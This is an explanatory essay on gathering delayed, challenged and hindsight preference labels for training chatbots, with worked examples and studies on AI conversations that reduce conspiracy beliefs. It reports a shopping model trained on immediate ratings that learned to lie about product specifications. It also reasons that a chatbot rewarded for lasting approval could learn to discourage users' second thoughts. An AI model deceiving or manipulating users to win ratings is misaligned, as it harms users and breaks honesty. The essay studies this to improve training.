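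The Cornell students reconsidered their choices in eight rounds over the two sessions. Benjamin and colleagues concluded that eight rounds were not enough for the choices to converge, and did not know whether more rounds would remove more conflicts. If the number of conflicts had stopped falling after the sixth round, that would have been a good reason to expect few changes in the seventh and eighth, but a much weaker reason to expect no changes once the students had retired and were living on the money.

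## What a delayed label certifies

A woman asks a chatbot whether she should leave her job at a bank to open a bakery. The chatbot's developer pays people to choose the better of two replies, one encouraging and one focused on the risks. Most decide within a minute. The developer can train the chatbot on those answers, or ask the same people again two weeks later and train it on what they say then. How much better the delayed labels are depends on what the raters did in the meantime and how the developer asks again.

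### Five ways of asking again

| Protocol | What a good result would establish |
|---|---|
| Ask again after two weeks | People still give this answer after two weeks of ordinary life. |
| Ask again and show the first answer | People will stand by this answer when they know it was theirs. |
| Ask after a prompt to reconsider | The answer survives people's own second thoughts. |
| Ask after the best objections from several sides | The answer survives these objections, in the form and order in which people read them. |
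| Randomize delay and challenge separately | Waiting changes few of a group's answers, and so does a challenge, whether people answer at once or later. |

Showing people their first answer changes the question. It usefully lets someone who picked the wrong reply by mistake correct it, but someone who would have answered differently this time may keep the old answer to avoid seeming fickle. More people might then repeat their answers without anyone having become surer.

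A prompt to reconsider gives people no new information, so the result depends on what they already know. A rater who has never run a business may think for ten minutes without considering rent. Second thoughts can also be temporary, as they seem to have been for the students who wrote down their reasons before choosing a poster. A developer who uses a prompt should therefore wait before recording the label.

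Objections need to come from several sides because a single objection challenges some raters' judgments and supports others'. The developer might argue that the encouraging reply leaves out how many new bakeries close, that the cautious one leaves out the woman's savings and experience, and that both give advice before it is clear what she wants from the change. The order of arguments can affect the outcome, so different raters should read them in different orders.

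### The same delayed labels from two different groups

Suppose the raters come from the town and the debating club described earlier. In both places, 95 percent of people repeat their answer after a delay. This is because few people in the town think about the question again, and few in the club change their minds when they rethink it. The developer recruits 800 people in each place and randomly divides them into four groups of 200. Two groups read the objections right after their first answer, and two do not. In each pair, one group answers again immediately and the other after two weeks.

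The table gives hypothetical results, as the percentage who repeat their first answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, it assumes that nobody answers carelessly.

| | Second answer at once | Second answer after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **Town, no objections** | 100 | 95 |
| **Town, objections** | 40 | 50 |
| **Club, no objections** | 100 | 95 |
| **Club, objections** | 95 | 95 |

Waiting alone changed 5 answers in 100 in both the town and the club. After two weeks, reading the objections had changed another 45 in the town and none in the club, so identical delayed labels came from very different states of mind. Some of the effect in the town wore off. Sixty percent switched right after reading the objections, but only 50 percent held the opposite answer two weeks later. With groups of 200, the margin of error is about 8 points for the 45-point effect in the town and about 4 points for the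 zero effect in the club.

Random assignment is important because people who reconsider of their own accord may have been less sure to begin with. The developer therefore can't just compare raters who happened to discuss the question with those who didn't.

The experiment shows that about half of the townspeople would switch after reading the objections, but we can't tell from the answers of those who only waited which of them would. If the developer wants labels that have survived a challenge, every rater who supplies a label has to be challenged.

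Reconsidering at a researcher's request may differ from reconsidering of one's own accord, so half of the townspeople would not necessarily change their minds if they ever thought about the question. People who return to a question by themselves usually have a reason, such as the failure of a friend's bakery. They can take a week over it and ask someone who knows the trade. In the experiment, they read objections that the developer chose and may guess that the developer wants them to switch, which could make them change their answers too easily. But people working through a long list of tasks for pay may also skim the objections, so they might have changed their minds more often if they had thought about the question at home.

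The club's result is ambiguous too. Its members may have found the objections weak, or they may enjoy defending whatever they said first. To find out, the developer could give some of them information that ought to change their answer, for example that the reply they preferred gets the bakery's monthly costs wrong by a factor of ten. If 95 percent still give the same answer, most are entrenched or did not read the correction. If most switch, their earlier refusal to change looks more like good judgment. Even then, the result applies only to objections like those in the experiment, just as the 3 percent limit after a hundred random challenges applied only to the pool those challenges came from.

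### Waiting and finding out

People who judge later may also know how things turned out. If the woman herself rates the chatbot's reply after running the bakery for a year, she knows how many customers came. *Hindsight* means judging with knowledge of the consequences, and it is separate from delay. The paid raters can wait two weeks and learn nothing about the bakery, and a researcher can tell people the consequences of a choice within minutes.

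Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, gave people hindsight without any delay. They were concerned about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train a chatbot to produce replies that people rate highly. A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a conversation has to predict how well the purchase will turn out, and false claims by the assistant can make her prediction too optimistic. The paper distinguishes two quantities:

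foresight value = expected benefit, given what the customer believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected benefit, given a separate model of the world

The assistant's claims can change the customer's beliefs, but the developer can keep them from affecting the world model by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. Liang and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate what would happen after the purchase before collecting the rating. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the assistant has no incentive to distort it.

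Language models also played the customers during training, in simulated shops, restaurants and course-advising sessions. In the shop, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution. A customer scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Training on ratings from the end of the conversation raised satisfaction but lowered this score, and one model learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and the score.

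Liang and colleagues then tested the shopping models with 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, questioned a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

| | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on hindsight ratings |
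|---|---|---|
| **First rating, out of 5** | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| **Second rating, out of 5** | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| **Score for the purchase** | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| **Regret rate** | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed, so they didn't show that one of the models was misleading people. A fact about the product revealed this. If buyers had waited two weeks with the television still in its box, most would presumably have given the same rating again.

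The experiment tested the chatbot's advice but not the customers' wants. Participants wanted 8K resolution because the instructions told them to, so their second ratings could not show whether anyone would want it after reflection. People can also underrate good advice in hindsight when luck affects the outcome. Suppose the chatbot correctly tells a woman that nine in ten new bakeries fail. If she opens one anyway and succeeds, she may rate the advice badly, although it was the best available at the time.

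Some methods use hindsight without asking a person for a second judgment. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message. Suppose a user complains that they had asked for only yes or no. The method compares how likely each word of the original reply was with how likely it would have been if the model had already seen the complaint. Words that become less likely probably contributed to the problem, so training discourages them. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The model acts as its own teacher and reassesses each recorded action using the task and what happened next. These methods can use evidence that would otherwise go unused, but they can't show what a user would think after living with the result for a year.

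When people do look back, their verdict may depend on when someone asks them. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of regret about social media, cites earlier research finding that people regret what they have done more in the short term, while regret about what they have not done builds up over the long run. A woman who leaves the bank may resent the chatbot's encouragement within a month, while one who stays may not resent its caution until she is sixty. A developer who collected labels after a month would mostly record regret about leaving, and could end up with an overcautious chatbot.

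People can also regret an action for reasons that have little to do with the advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations for signs that AI systems have weakened people's control over their own lives. It counts a regretted action only if the person links the regret to having followed the AI's guidance. By that rule, if a woman regrets opening a bakery on a chatbot's advice because her business partner stole the money, her regret does not count against the advice.

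### What a two-month follow-up adds

A follow-up is especially informative after a challenge because it shows whether the challenge had a lasting effect. The best-known example concerns conspiracy theories. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) note that individuals' beliefs in them are often stable over time, and that believers can treat a lack of evidence as a sign of how well the conspirators covered their tracks.

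In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then to rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Participants then spent about eight minutes discussing the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model instructed to argue against it. In the first of two experiments, their belief fell by 16.8 points more than that of a control group who discussed something unrelated. The researchers asked for ratings again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant change from those given straight after the conversation. About 14 percent of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

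These figures come from the original analysis, which contained errors. In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that a coding error added extra rows to the public dataset, and that the analysis did not apply the screening rules as the article described. The corrected dataset that Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted in September 2026 has 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The reduction is still about 20 percent, and it still lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

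Participants' ratings were still lower two months after the conversation, so politeness and being unable to think of a reply on the spot are poor explanations for the change. Two months gave them time to think of replies, return to their usual sources and forget much of what the AI had told them. But the follow-up did not measure how often they met arguments for their old theory. Their new doubts may have lasted partly through inertia, as the old belief may have before the conversation.

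The delay also doesn't show that people changed their minds for good reasons. Experiments that varied the conversation provide better evidence of that. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that the effect remained when participants knew that the AI was trying to persuade them, when its messages were half as long, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI was told to persuade people without factual evidence and arguments. We would expect this if people were responding to evidence, or to what they took to be evidence.

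Most people did not abandon their theory. In the first experiment, 27 percent of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. With only a yes-or-no question, nearly three-quarters of the treatment group might have appeared unmoved, although many had become less sure. Across both experiments, the effect was only about 6 points among people who said the theory was extremely important to their worldview, which suggests that some of them were more entrenched.

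It would be useful to know whether beliefs that rest on false claims last as long. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. In one experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them. When the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, arguing for the theory raised belief by 4.6 points and arguing against lowered it by 11.0.

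The researchers corrected the false claims immediately after the second rating, so the experiments could not measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted. In the experiment without safeguards, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its original level. The new beliefs therefore did not survive a strong challenge, in which people learned that the AI had misled them, but they might have lasted for months without it. The two-month result is not evidence that true beliefs last longer than false ones.

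Researchers can also use a follow-up to ask about a new case, which tests whether the effect of a challenge carries over. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested debunking conversations held within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 7 points relative to an unrelated conversation. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police arrested a second gunman, and people who had the debunking conversation were less likely to think that the truth about this incident would remain hidden. About a month after Kirk's death, the debunking conversation had made no detectable difference to beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, but it had slightly reduced general belief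 in conspiracies.

The researchers also tested whether people whose beliefs fell most during the first session believed less in the later conspiracy. They treat this analysis as suggestive because they didn't randomly assign how much people changed their minds. A more open-minded person might change their mind more during the conversation and judge the next event more carefully, even if the conversation had no lasting effect.

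### If persistence becomes the target

A developer might go further and train on persistence itself, either by keeping only labels that people repeat or by rewarding a chatbot when users still approve of its advice two weeks later. The problems described here are predictions based on how such training would work, not experimental results.

Keeping only repeated labels would favor people who never reconsider. Suppose 500 raters never reconsider the bakery question, while another 500 reconsider it every two weeks and a fifth of them change their answer each time. The developer asks everyone five more times and keeps only the labels that never change. All 500 raters in the first group remain, but only 500 × 0.8⁵, or 164, in the second. The unreflective raters' share rises from half to three-quarters. If 70 percent of them prefer the encouraging reply, compared with 40 percent of the reflective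 raters, support for that reply rises from 55 to 63 percent, assuming that supporters and opponents are equally likely to change their minds.

This does not happen if the developer simply uses each person's latest answer, because people who change their minds stay in the data. Some methods go further and give recent labels more weight. In *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024), a label from time t has the weight

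γ^(T − 1 − t)

where T is the present and γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.9 and labels arrive weekly, a label that is ten weeks older than the latest one counts about 35 percent as much. The weight depends only on the date, so a careful answer from last spring counts for less than a careless one from yesterday. Keswani and colleagues suggest such methods for legitimate changes of mind, and methods that tolerate noisy labels for random ones.

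Rewarding a chatbot for lasting approval creates a different problem, because its replies can influence whether people reconsider. Suppose 40 percent of users reconsider its advice within two weeks and half of these turn against it, so 80 percent still approve. If the advice were better and only a quarter of those who reconsidered turned against it, approval would rise to 90 percent. Approval would also rise to 90 percent if the advice stayed the same but half as many people reconsidered. Both changes earn the same reward, and discouraging second thoughts may be easier than improving the advice. The chatbot could leave out the alternatives, tell the woman that successful founders never look back, or urge her to sign the lease today. Training would make such replies more common because they earn more reward, even if the chatbot didn't intend to discourage second thoughts.

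Two studies offer some indirect evidence for this prediction. Liang and colleagues trained shopping models on immediate ratings, and the models learned to mislead the customers who gave those ratings. In the browser-extension study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, some people lost trust in an AI system's advice after checking it, and a chatbot that discouraged checking might have kept its high ratings. But neither study rewarded persistence, so the prediction remains an inference.

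The danger is smaller when users will discover bad advice anyway. Someone who buys a television with the wrong resolution may well notice within two weeks, so a reward for lasting approval would discourage lying about the resolution. The danger is greater when the consequences are slow or hard to judge, as with moral and political questions, or when users never see how the alternative would have turned out.

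The developer could reduce the incentive by challenging a random sample of users with objections from an independent source and rewarding only the approval that survives. The chatbot could then do little to keep those users from hearing objections. But training might instead favor replies that make users hard to persuade, for example by rehearsing answers to likely objections, as McGuire's rebuttals did. The developer would therefore also need to include challenges that ought to succeed, such as a correction of a serious mistake in the advice, and reward the chatbot when users change their minds in response.

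### What waiting is still good for

Delayed labels have a good defense, which is that they help to remove momentary noise. Suppose each answer has a 15 percent chance of departing from the rater's usual view, and that these lapses are independent. If the developer uses only first answers, 15 percent of the labels will be wrong. If the developer asks a yes-or-no question twice and keeps only the answers that match, a label is wrong only when both answers are lapses. The error rate is then

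0.15² / (0.15² + 0.85²) = 0.03

or 3 percent. The cost is that about a quarter of raters give answers that do not match, and the developer loses their labels.

The delay makes independence more plausible, because a bad mood or the charm of a fluent reply will usually have worn off after two weeks. Hardly anyone thinks that what a person would want after full reflection depends on such passing influences. Removing their effects therefore brings the labels closer to an idealized preference in one respect, even if the raters never reconsider anything.

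Discarding the answers that do not match would also remove many hard cases and leave a training set made up mostly of easy ones, because people in the kidney experiments contradicted themselves most often about the hardest pairs of patients. It would be better to show the raters who contradicted themselves both of their answers and the best objections to each, then ask once more. The developer should also challenge some of the raters who gave the same answer twice, since nearly all of the townspeople did that too.
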